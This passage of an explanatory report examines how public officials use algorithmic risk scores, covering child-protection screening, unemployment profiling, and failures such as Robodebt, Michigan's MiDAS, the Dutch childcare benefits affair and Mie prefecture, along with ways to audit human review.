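A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed a rare test of how officials use scores at work. Screeners on the county's child protection hotline decide which reports to send for investigation. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chances that a child will be removed from home or reported again. If the removal score for any child is 18 or more, the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close the report.

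After the launch, the county discovered that the system had been reading certain facts about families as zero. Most scores were still correct or close, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions. They studied 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

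The screeners had been taking the tool into account. They sent about 45% of reports for investigation both before and after the launch, but they chose different ones. Among reports whose correct removal score was 18 or more, the share they sent rose from 58% to 71%. The need for a supervisor's approval may explain part of this rise.

Reviewers also did not follow the tool blindly. They sent 66% of the reports that the screen marked for near-automatic investigation to be investigated, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. They sent almost 60% of reports whose displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, compared with about 30% of other reports with the same displayed scores. Later outcomes supported their choices, as more than half of the investigated reports with a score that was too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

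De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that screeners could often make up for a wrong score, but the screeners did not necessarily spot the fault. Even if a screener had ignored the score, their decisions would have matched the correct score more closely than the wrong one, because the screener and the correct score both drew on the family's history. The screeners clearly kept using the call and the county's records after the tool arrived.

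They also compensated well for scores that were too low, but they clearly compensated for scores that were too high only at the top of the scale. Even there, they sent more than half of the wrongly marked reports to investigation. Some of these reports may have warranted it for reasons that the tool had no data on. For a family with nothing to hide, though, a score that was too high was the more worrying error.

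The county's screeners had learned to assess calls before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. Screeners also saw the score without an explanation. An explanation might have exposed the fault by showing a zero where there should have been a five, or it might have persuaded screeners not to look at the records themselves.

### Keeping one's own opinion

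In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of possible abuse or neglect. The county had randomly assigned teams to see a risk score or not. Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report. Teams with access to a score were supposed to form a first view of the case, look at the score, and then decide.

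The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years. Caseworkers treated it differently depending on where it fell:

- **A high or low score that matched their view** reassured them. The researchers saw no case in which a team questioned a score it agreed with.
- **A score in the middle** told them nothing they could use. Of a 12, one caseworker said, "That's a very neutral number for me. I don't know what that means."
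- **A score that contradicted their view** started a discussion about what was wrong with the tool. Caseworkers said that it gave too much weight to the past or to single facts such as alcohol abuse, and that it knew nothing about the current situation.

Only two decisions changed because of a score. One team had planned to close a report of physical abuse, but reconsidered how uncertain the evidence was after seeing a score of 16. Another team saw a score of 20 on a report of sexual abuse and alerted the colleagues who were already looking into the family.

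Caseworkers in Douglas County had some good reasons to resist the tool. It did not use the report in front of them, as they had learned in training. It also predicted removal within two years, while they had to decide whether the report needed an investigation now. But even a middling score was informative, because the screen displayed the predicted removal rate for every score, from below 5% for scores under 9 to 35% for a score of 20. The teams discussed only the score. Someone has to tell staff how a score of 12 should affect a yes-or-no decision, and nobody in Douglas County had done so.

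Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant statistical link between scores and decisions, but this is weak evidence because there were so few cases. Their figures are consistent with the odds of an investigation being about three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. The transcripts are more convincing, although the caseworkers knew that researchers were filming them and the tool was still new.

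Three of the same researchers ran a larger randomised trial in the county. Teams with access to the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports, and no less likely to close low-risk ones. This fits the transcripts, in which both changes of mind led to more scrutiny of a family. Fear of blame can push benefits reviewers towards refusal, and it may also push these teams towards investigation.

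### Polish staff who hardly ever said no

*What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2020) describes a profiling tool that every public employment office in Poland had to use from 2014 to 2019. The tool sorted job seekers into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Before that, staff judged who was vulnerable by criteria set in law, and critics complained that this left too much to individual officials. The three profiles contained 2%, 65% and 33% of people, according to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018).

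Staff in Poland could change the profile the tool assigned, but AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in early statistics they did so in just under one case in 100. That would be reasonable only if the tool almost never assigned the wrong profile, and staff did not think it was that accurate. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) uses interviews, documents and statistics to examine why officials who were critical of the algorithm were so reluctant to correct it.

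Their explanation is mostly about the workplace rather than officials' psychology. The policy was ambiguous, the system monitored staff electronically, and much depended on local managers and working conditions. AlgorithmWatch mentions a lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors, which fits the warnings about recorded changes described earlier. An official under these conditions can see that a profile is wrong and still leave it unchanged, which is not automation bias in the psychologists' sense. Training in critical thinking would do little to change this, because the official already knows the profile is wrong.

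Some staff also worked around the tool without openly correcting it. For example, an official who enters an answer differently to get a better profile has overruled the tool, but the statistics count this as agreement. An override rate of 1% therefore includes only official disagreement, and the real rate of disagreement could be much higher.

### Are overrides any better than the algorithm?

Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, tested whether caseworkers make good use of their freedom to disagree with an algorithm. The study covered 130,705 decisions that 892 Swedish employment caseworkers made about people who became unemployed in 2022. The algorithm used 26 facts to predict who would soon find work. It recommended that people with good prospects search for a job on their own and that the others join a programme, such as coaching or training. Caseworkers saw the recommendation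 but not the score, then met the job seeker remotely and made the decision.

Caseworkers departed from the recommendation in 13.5% of cases. To find out whether this helped, Rambjer looked at the people they left to search alone. If a caseworker sorts well, these are the people most likely to find work without help, so a large share of them should find it.

To make the same calculation for the algorithm, Rambjer had to estimate how people sent to programmes would have done on their own, which nobody can observe. The booking system made this possible because job seekers picked a time and got whichever caseworker was free. All caseworkers therefore dealt with similar people, but some left more of them to search alone than others did. Rambjer used these differences to estimate what would happen if a caseworker left everybody to search alone.

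The algorithm sorted people slightly better than the caseworkers did. Among those left to search alone, the share who found full-time work within six months was 1.3 percentage points lower under the caseworkers than it would have been under the algorithm. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm. However, by the employment service's own figures, the algorithm was right in just 68% of cases, compared with 57% for random classification. The service replaced it in 2023.

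A programme may do most good for someone who is not at the greatest risk, so Rambjer also looked at employment among everyone, including those in programmes. After six months, people whose caseworker departed from the algorithm at the average rate were about 1.4 percentage points less likely to have full-time work than people whose caseworker always followed it. After 12 months the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Some programmes may take longer than that to help people find work.

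The overrides differed. Caseworkers had to give a reason when they let a job seeker search alone despite a recommendation of coaching and similar help. Rambjer compared the results with the share of all job seekers expected to find full-time work within six months if everyone searched alone, which was 55.6%.

| Reason for letting the person search alone | Cases | Share who found work, compared with 55.6% |
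|---|---|---|
| Already working or about to start a job | 1,164 | 23.5 points higher |
| Good chance of finding work, in the caseworker's judgement | 502 | 6.8 points higher |
| Already getting help from a body funded by employers and unions | 295 | 16.5 points lower |
| On the board of a company | 448 | 17.5 points lower |
| Declined the programme | 195 | 32.0 points lower |

Caseworkers did best when they knew a concrete fact that the algorithm lacked, such as a job starting next month. Their general impression of someone's chances also had some value. They did worst when they deferred to people who did not want to take part. The low figures for company directors and people receiving other help reflect rules that made both groups ineligible for programmes, rather than errors of judgement.

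Caseworkers also changed who got help. The algorithm recommended programmes for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of people born in Sweden. Rambjer thinks this gap was wider than their job prospects justified. Caseworkers narrowed it by sending 15.3% of immigrants and 12.7% of Swedish-born people to programmes. The change may not have helped Swedish-born people. The more a caseworker departed from the algorithm, the fewer of them found work within six months, while employment among immigrants did not change.

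Discretion made things worse in Sweden, but the findings of other studies are mixed. Rambjer cites a field experiment in child protection by Grimon and Mills (2025) as a case in which people and an algorithm did better together, and a study of judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) as a case in which discretion made predictions less accurate on average.

### Why some reviewers defer and others disregard the score

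The four groups of officials worked under very different conditions.

| Office | What staff knew besides the output | Cost of disagreeing | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | An interview with the job seeker | A recorded change and possible questions from above | Changed just under 1% of profiles |
| Allegheny County | The call and the county's records | A supervisor's approval for the highest scores | Closed 34% of the reports marked for near-automatic investigation |
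| Douglas County | The report, the family's history and colleagues' views | Little, though a supervisor might object | Changed two decisions because of a score |
| Swedish employment service | A meeting with the job seeker | A written reason or a committee's approval for some changes | Departed from 13.5% of recommendations |

In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) groups the influences on Polish staff into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, and argues that earlier research concentrated on the limits of human thinking. Comparing the four offices also suggests that context matters. But the offices differ in many ways at once, and no researcher changed one condition at a time, so each explanation needs to be checked against the others.

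**Private information**, meaning what the reviewer knows and the model does not, is the best-supported explanation for good overrides. The Swedish overrides were most accurate when the caseworker knew something definite, and Allegheny's screeners could hear the call and open the file. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Polish staff also interviewed people and still left the profile unchanged. Private information seems necessary for a good override but not sufficient.

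The effort and risk of disagreeing with a score matter, but requiring approval need not stop reviewers from doing it. Allegheny's screeners closed a third of the reports for which they needed a supervisor's approval to do so. Asking a supervisor about a difficult call is normal in child protection. Polish staff had reason to think that a change would count against them, which seems to deter people more than an extra step does.

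**Accountability** can make reviewers either less or more likely to defer to a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias. In Poland, however, accountability seems to have made staff more obedient to the system, and one team in Douglas County worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision "because of the score". The most likely explanation is that people prepare for the question they expect. Agreeing with the system is safe if they expect to be asked why they departed from it, but they have to look for evidence if they expect to be asked for it.

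**Workload** also fits the pattern. Staff in Poland were rushed, and discussions in Douglas County lasted 12 minutes. Experiments elsewhere also link time pressure to overreliance. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) argues that productivity targets turn scrutiny into routine acceptance. Spatola's own experiments suggest that people who get used to direct answers from a system become worse at noticing its obvious errors. But none of the four studies of officials measured how the same staff behaved with more or less time.

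The timing of the score may explain much of what happened in Douglas County. The teams formed an opinion before they saw the score and then defended it. If they had seen the score before reading the report, they might have leaned towards it instead. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody there tested the other order. Showing the score late protects independent judgement, but a team that has already made up its mind may reject a correct score.

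Part of the conflict disappears if we distinguish agreeing with a score from being influenced by it. In Douglas County, staff welcomed scores that matched their view and explained away those that did not, so they kept their first opinion either way. This would look like deference to someone who saw only the matching cases and like aversion to someone who saw only the others. In Poland, however, staff let a result stand even though they disagreed with it.

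How reviewers use a score probably also depends on the kind of prediction. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most research on automation bias concerns questions that someone can check now, such as whether an engine is failing, while most research on algorithm aversion concerns forecasts of what people will do. A benefits reviewer who compares two rent figures is closer to the first case, while a caseworker who predicts whether a child will be safe in two years is making a forecast that can't yet be checked.

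### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, thinks governments have built their rules on an assumption that nobody tested. By oversight Green means a person's judgement at the moment the algorithm gives its output, as distinct from public scrutiny of the system as a whole. The argument has four steps:

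1. Governments treat human oversight as the safeguard that makes a risky algorithm acceptable. Green examined 41 laws, bills and official guidelines that call for it. Twenty of them restrict decisions that are "solely" automated.
2. People cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. Green concludes this from research on how people work with algorithms.
3. Oversight rules therefore legitimise flawed tools. They reassure the public without removing the danger, and they let agencies and vendors shift the blame to front-line staff.
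4. Agencies should therefore have to prove their case in advance. They would explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision and give evidence that the planned oversight works. They could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved this justification.

Green would require the office to show that its reviewers succeed. At present, critics have to show that reviewers are failing, often without access to the office's records. Green does not want to ban algorithms or remove people from decisions.

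The first step describes European law fairly well, since human review can take a decision outside the ban in Article 22. The law also requires the human involvement to be meaningful, which makes it stricter than a rule that only requires someone to be present. But the Dutch Tax Administration could not show that the human involvement it reported was meaningful, which is the gap Green is concerned about.

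The second step is too strong if it means that review never works. Allegheny's screeners limited the damage from wrong scores, and Swedish caseworkers knew about jobs that the algorithm had no data on. But Green's claim was about whether review works "reliably", and the screeners still sent more than half of the wrongly marked reports for investigation, while four in five Swedish caseworkers did worse than the algorithm at sorting people by their chances of finding work. Together, these findings support the more modest premise that review works in some offices and fails in others, and that nobody can tell which from the written rules.

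Another objection is that review has purposes besides catching errors. People may want a human to hear them out, and someone has to take responsibility for the decision. Green accepts that justice in individual cases requires human judgement. But an office that keeps reviewers for these reasons should say so, and should not also count those reviewers as protection against a bad model.

The third step is a claim about how institutions behave, and there is less evidence for it. Some agencies surely feel safer buying a doubtful tool because a person will sign off on the result. Others do not, such as Japan's Children and Families Agency, which refused to treat human review as an excuse for an inaccurate custody score.

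The last step is difficult in practice because the most convincing evidence about review comes from officials at work, and an office cannot collect it without using the tool. A strict version of Green's rule would therefore block the pilot that could produce the evidence it requires. Delay can also do harm if the existing process is worse than the tool, as it may have been in Amsterdam, where caseworkers had their own biases. An office could first test reviewers on old and invented cases, then ask for approval of a small pilot with an end date. Publishing the evidence would let outsiders check it, but public approval would not make it any sounder.

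The weaker premise is enough to support most of Green's conclusion. If the quality of review depends on time, information and the fear of blame, a ministry cannot assume that reviewers in an office that works like Poland's will perform as Allegheny's did, so each office has to measure its own reviewers.

### How to tell whether review works

Most offices that measure how reviewers use scores count overrides. Sweden's figures show how little this number means. The overall rate of 13.5% combines departures from about 9% of recommendations to search alone and about 54% of recommendations to join a programme. Even these rates depend on how decisions are defined, because Rambjer had no record of many of them and usually counted people as searching alone if they had not started a programme within three months. Some of these people may have dropped out without a caseworker overruling the algorithm.

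The accuracy of overrides says more, if the office compares it with the right figure. In the invented office with 2,070 flags, 71% of the flags are wrong, so someone who cleared flags by tossing a coin would be right 71% of the time. In general:

share of overrides that are right by chance = 1 − precision

The table compares the careful reviewer from the previous section with one who clears the same number of flags at random.

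| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Flags cleared | 1,413 | 1,413 |
| Cleared flags that were wrong | 94% | 71% |
| Share of all wrong flags cleared | 90% | 68% |
| Share of all right flags cleared | 15% | 68% |
| Difference between the last two rows | 75 points | 0 points |

The difference in the bottom row is the best single measure of a reviewer's skill, because a reviewer cannot raise it just by clearing more or fewer flags. A reviewer who accepts or rejects every flag scores zero. The measure also works for models with different precision.

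To calculate it, the office has to find out whether flags were correct, including those that reviewers cleared as well as those they upheld. Nobody normally rechecks a cleared claim. The office can draw a random sample from each group and ask experts to judge the cases again without seeing the first decision. If 94 of 100 sampled cleared flags turn out to have been wrong, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to rule out luck.

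The planted cases described earlier are quicker, because the office already knows the answers. Allegheny's software fault was in effect an accidental test of this kind. A deliberate test should include correct scores as well as scores that are too high or too low, because otherwise a reviewer could pass by distrusting every score. Allegheny's screeners would have looked better on the scores that were too low than on those that were too high, and a single overall mark would have hidden that difference.

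The office should repeat the test after some months because new reviewers are often alert. Spatola recommends checking whether people still detect failures after long exposure to a system. Reviewers may also recognise a planted file and check it more carefully, so good results indicate what they can do but may overstate how well they review files when busy.

Paired test cases can reveal selective adherence. The office prepares two copies of a file that differ only in the claimant's name and shows each reviewer one of them. Suppose reviewers uphold the flag in 40% of 400 reviews under one name and 50% of 400 under the other. The 10-point gap is larger than the margin of error of about 7 points, so the name probably made a difference. This effect is harder to detect in ordinary case records, because real claimants with different names also differ in other ways.

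None of these tests measures how much the score changes decisions. To measure that, an office can choose at random which teams see the score, as Douglas County did. If both groups make the same decisions, the score is having no effect. If their decisions differ, the office still has to find out which group was right.

Later outcomes can be useful evidence, but they need careful interpretation. In Allegheny County, the share of investigations that led to services or joined an open case rose from 37% before the tool was introduced to 44% afterwards. Better targeting may explain the rise, but other changes over the same years could also have contributed. The measure also depends on another official's decision to open a case.

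Individual reviewers also differ in skill. An office can identify the best and learn from them only if it assigns cases at random, as the Swedish booking system in effect did. Otherwise the reviewer with the easiest files will look the most skilled. The Swedish caseworkers who did better than the algorithm were no more experienced or better paid than the rest, and they followed its recommendations more often. An office that chose reviewers for their seniority or readiness to disagree with the algorithm would therefore probably have chosen the wrong people.

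## When a score was treated as the answer

A reviewer's skill makes no difference if the office acts on a result before anyone reviews it. Australia sent out demands for money without that review, and the US state of Michigan issued findings of fraud without it. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, an official examined each flagged file without knowing why the model had selected it. In the Japanese prefecture of Mie, the press blamed a score for a decision that staff appear to have made without using it.

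### Robodebt: how averaging invents a debt

Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was meant to recover overpaid welfare. It used a fixed rule rather than a learned model, but the Department of Human Services (DHS) treated a reason to look at a file as proof of a debt, and an office can make the same mistake with a score.

DHS compared the income people had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. By law, a person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the employer's figure often covered a whole year, so DHS's computer divided that figure evenly among the fortnights.

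Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. She earns nothing while on benefit and declares this correctly.

| Each fortnight on benefit | Actual | After averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
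| Benefit due | A$550 | A$125 |
| Benefit paid | A$550 | A$550 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$425 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent debt comes to A$5,525. DHS often added a 10% penalty, which would bring it to almost A$6,078. Her yearly income and everything she declared are correct. The debt appears only because averaging moved half her wages into months when she had none.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, who studied the method for the royal commission on Robodebt, notes in Austaxpolicy that steady earnings are unlikely for many people on benefits, particularly students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

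### The checks that DHS withdrew

DHS had compared these records for years, but only to choose files for review. Staff used to examine the roughly 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, according to the royal commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). An officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details.

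Under Robodebt, DHS planned 866,857 reviews for three past financial years and wanted most of them to run online without staff. Recipients had to disprove the employer's figure. If they did not reply, or could not explain the difference, the computer averaged the income and raised a debt. People had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although DHS's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that people would respond online.

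People who agreed with the letter could be harmed as much as those who ignored it. Some confirmed the yearly total because it was correct, but nobody had warned them that DHS would then spread it over fortnights in which they had not worked. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

The savings forecast had a selective labels problem. Staff had already reviewed the most suspicious files for each year, and the commission thought those files had probably yielded most of the money. Officials still appear to have reasoned that the hundreds of thousands of unexamined discrepancies must contain a great deal of debt. A random sample of the remaining files would have tested the forecast before the government put it in the budget.

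### Five years of warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that went to cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change.

The errors became public soon after September 2016, when DHS began sending 20,000 letters a week. Newspapers reported demonstrably wrong debts, and some people first heard of theirs from a debt collector. DHS paused the online system in January 2017 to fix practical problems, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The system resumed after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded in April that it met the legal requirements. DSS officials had given the Ombudsman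 a false account of their department's earlier legal advice.

Tribunal members were setting aside debts because income averaging alone could not prove them. DHS corrected those cases without appealing but kept averaging other recipients' income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients could not easily learn of them. The manager of the appeals branch later told the royal commission that she had not read a key 2017 ruling and that nobody could read all 13,000 decisions a year (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023).

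An outside law firm advised in a 2018 draft that averaging was not permissible, but the draft was never finalised. The government changed course only after two people took their cases to the Federal Court and after the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, reached the same conclusion in September 2019. In November it announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaged income alone.

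The royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 people. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The budget package that contained Robodebt had been expected to save A$1.7 billion.

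In its 2026 report, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. The Commission did not refer either official for prosecution because key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal court.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It asked the government to consider a common legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. Where agencies use such decisions, it wanted a clear path to review, a plain explanation, and access for independent experts to the underlying rules. It also wanted a system for alerting senior officials to important tribunal rulings. Services Australia, which replaced DHS, counts 56 recommendations and says the government accepted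 all of them at least in principle.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the changes to the budget process and to agencies' dealings with the Ombudsman are in place. The general framework was still not in place in September 2026. *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), a press article on the independent MP Kate Chaney's website, reports that the government was still consulting on the framework when she introduced her own bill. Agencies were already using automated tools. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Ombudsman was investigating complaints about a tool that classifies older people's eligibility for care funding. Human assessors collect the data, but the tool makes the classification.

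### Michigan: fraud findings without a reviewer

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced its MiDAS system in October 2013. When claimants' and employers' records disagreed, MiDAS sent the claimant an online questionnaire. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, MiDAS could issue a finding of fraud that no official had reviewed. Many had stopped claiming benefits long before and no longer checked their online accounts. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount, and the state could collect it from wages and tax refunds.

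An overpayment is fraud only if the person misled the agency on purpose. Two records that disagree can suggest a mistake, but they can't show who made it or why.

MiDAS produced 53,633 fraud findings between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state later reviewed some of them and found that 93% of those were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Associated Press (2017) reports that this rate applies to findings made by the computer system. A reversed finding may still have involved an overpayment, since people can be overpaid through an honest mistake.

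In 2017 the agency completed a larger review that also covered cases staff had handled. About 85% of roughly 40,000 fully automated findings were wrong, compared with 44% of about 22,600 findings with some human involvement. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not exactly measure the effect of staff involvement. But staff involvement was not a reliable safeguard, since nearly half of those findings were false accusations.

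The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency ended fully automated fraud findings in 2015. In 2022, after the state's highest court had allowed claimants to sue for damages, Michigan agreed to pay US$20 million to settle a class action. The agency's press release *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (December 2023) still described the technology as antiquated and due for replacement.

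### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch Tax Administration pays childcare benefit to hundreds of thousands of households. It used a risk classification model to score applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Officials reviewed applications with high scores by hand before making a decision, a step missing from most Robodebt cases.

According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021), however, officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. They could not check the reason for the flag, so they had to search the whole file for something wrong. When a benefit is complicated, a determined search of the file will often turn up a missing signature or an unpaid contribution.

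Dutch News (2021), citing Amnesty International's research, reported that one of the model's inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" and that applicants without it got higher scores. The tax authorities also kept secret blacklists of people suspected of fraud, based partly on unsubstantiated tips. A press article archived in the AI Incident Database reports that being on a blacklist raised a person's score. An old suspicion could therefore lead to a new check, and the person had no way to find out or object.

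Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, published odds ratios comparing the odds of being selected or labelled for people of foreign descent with the odds for others. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

| Form of selection or label | 2014 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk classification model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Fraud team investigations (CAF) | 16.10 | – |
| Label of intent or gross negligence | 6.99 | 5.08 |
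| Blacklist | 5.25 | 3.90 |

An odds ratio of 5.74 means close to "5.74 times as likely" only when selection is rare. If the model selected 1% of other applicants, it would select about 5.5% of those of foreign descent, but if it selected 10% of the others, it would select about 39% of those of foreign descent. Nationality also may not have caused the whole gap, since the groups may differ in income or childcare use. Still, the largest ratio was for investigations run by a team of officials, so removing the model would not have solved the problem.

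The harm to families came largely from what followed a flag. Parents who had made a small mistake could face repaying a whole year's benefit or more, often tens of thousands of euros. Those labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence could also be denied an ordinary repayment plan. Some parents lost their homes or jobs. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the state promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim.

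The tax office was slow to make corrections even where the rule was clear. It should have deleted its records of dual nationality in 2014, but it still held them for 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, called the processing unlawful and discriminatory in July 2020. It fined the finance minister €2.75 million in November 2021, according to its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021).

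The wider practice continued after the scandal. The authority wrote in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed" in government use of algorithms, as quoted in Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). In May 2026 a state commission on discrimination recommended pausing data-driven profiling in fraud and crime enforcement until safeguards were in place, NL Times reported.

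### Mie: what 39% meant

In May 2023 a four-year-old girl died in the city of Tsu, and police arrested her mother. The local child consultation centre had decided in February 2022 not to take the girl into temporary custody. The Japan Times reported that the decision was based on an AI assessment, and much of the coverage mentioned a score of 39%.

The official review by Mie prefecture's review committee (2024) contradicts this. It found that staff hardly used the AI result in reaching the decision. Results were normally available only the next day, and login records did not show that the caseworker or a superior had looked at one on the day of the decision. Kishimoto and Kudo confirm that the 39% figure appeared the day after the decision. The head of the centre later said that the figure had not seemed out of place. Nobody has established whether it reassured anyone in the 15 months that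 followed.

The number meant that officials had taken children into custody in 39% of similar past cases, not that the girl had a 39% chance of coming to harm. Kishimoto and Kudo point out that centres often cannot take a child in because they have no room, and that Mie's two shelters had 35 places between them. A shortage of beds in earlier years would therefore lower the percentage without making any child safer.

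The girl's score of 39% was also not low by local standards. Officials had taken 14% of the children in the Mie test cases described earlier into custody. Her score was almost three times that rate, although the two sets of cases may not be fully comparable. Displaying the rate beside the score on the screen would have made this clear.

The score may also have been based on bad data. The system searched for past cases with similar answers on the risk assessment sheet, and the committee found that staff had ticked "no" for items they had not checked. Recording "unknown" as "no" would probably have made the case look less serious.

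The prefecture's own rules gave a clearer signal than the score. Slides from Mie's child consultation centre list facts that should prompt staff to consider custody, including an injury above the neck and losing contact with the parent or child during supervision. The nursery had reported bruises on both of the girl's cheeks and ears. She stopped attending in July 2022, and the nursery asked the centre more than once to visit. The centre realised only on 17 May 2023, nine days before she died, that it had not seen her for about ten months. Nobody updated the score during that time because staff could not meet the family.

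Mie now requires a face-to-face safety check of every child whose case the centre handles, and a new risk assessment when circumstances change. It also told staff to check the AI assessment consistently. The face-to-face checks address what went wrong, but checking the score more often will help only if staff know what it measures and enter the facts correctly.

### Signs an auditor could have seen

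**Silence taken as guilt** was visible in Robodebt before the launch, because only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots. The odds formula used earlier for flags also shows how much a missing reply proves:

odds of a debt after silence = odds before × (share of debtors who stay silent / share of others who stay silent)

If 20% of the people sent a letter owe money, and they are as likely as the others not to reply, someone who doesn't reply still has a 20% chance of owing money. If 75% of those who owe money and 50% of the others don't reply, that chance rises to only 27%. People who have moved house or stopped claiming will often miss the letter whether or not they owe anything.

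The number of successful appeals can look reassuringly low if the office reports it as a share of all decisions. If the office raises 1,000 debts, 50 people appeal and 40 win, it can report that only 4% of its decisions were reversed, even though 80% of those reviewed on appeal were wrong. The 80% rate may overstate the errors among the other 950 decisions, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the auditor should also read a random sample of those decisions. The reasons for the reversals matter too, because if a tribunal rejects averaging, every decision that relies on it contains the same error.

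An agency can use ordinary staffing records to see whether review time per case is falling, by dividing hours of review by cases decided. DHS went from about 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week. If a review had taken three hours, the same staff would have had less than four minutes for each letter.

Outsiders may be the first to notice **decisions that cluster in one group**. Dutch News (2019) reported that a daycare centre in Almere realised that half its parents had lost the childcare subsidy, and that almost all of them had foreign backgrounds. If 5% of parents nationally lost the subsidy, a centre with 60 parents would expect about three to lose it, and 30 could not plausibly be chance. The office might have an innocent explanation, such as a provider that had submitted false claims, but the auditor should ask how it selected those parents.

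In Mie, the warning sign was **an out-of-date score**. If there had been a weekly list of children whom nobody at the centre had seen since their last assessment, this girl would have been on it for months.

Reading the rules is not enough to find such problems. The Ombudsman examined Robodebt's business rules in 2017 and was satisfied that the debts were accurate on the information available to DHS. The problem was that DHS did not know what people had earned in each fortnight. An auditor could have checked a few dozen randomly chosen debts against employers' pay records. In Michigan, ten files would have been enough, because if 93% of findings are wrong, a random ten will almost certainly include at least seven wrong ones.

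## Monitoring a model in live use: UK benefit advances

In Australia and Michigan, checking a few dozen cases would have exposed the fault while the system was running. DWP, the UK benefits department, checks its model for Universal Credit advances by sending a random sample of requests to staff for comparison and measuring differences between groups. It publishes some of the results, and readers can learn more about the model from these than from DWP's summary of them.

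### How the model runs

DWP used to verify people's circumstances at a face-to-face appointment before paying an advance. After it moved applications online, about 100,000 suspected frauds worth £98 million to £147 million got through in 18 months, according to figures Trendall cites from the National Audit Office (NAO), the public spending watchdog. DWP responded with identity checks, data matching and the advances model. NAO dates the model's use from May 2022. The model was still DWP's only deployed machine learning model in October 2025, with four others in development and testing, according to NAO's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025).

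Staff review flagged requests without seeing the score or knowing that a model sent them. The control cases mixed with these are requests the model rated low risk, so DWP can also use them to look for fraud the model missed.

DWP states in its public record that a human makes all payment decisions, but in its fairness assessment it describes requests that no control picks up as "approved automatically". Human review therefore protects people from automated refusal but does not cover every payment.

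### What "2.9 times more effective" means

DWP's main evidence for the model is that it is 2.9 times more effective than random selection at finding fraud. To get this figure, DWP combines random samples of low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions", then divides the refusal rate among flagged requests by the refusal rate in the combined sample.

Suppose "equal proportions" means that half the sample was flagged and half was not. If staff refuse a share *p* of flagged requests and a share *m* of unflagged ones, the result is:

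p / ((p + m) / 2) = 2p / (p + m)

This is at most 2, when staff refuse no unflagged requests, so a result of 2.9 is impossible. DWP must have either reweighted the sample to match the real mix of requests or used "equal proportions" to mean that it drew the same percentage of each kind. DWP does not say which, but either method would make the sample representative of all requests.

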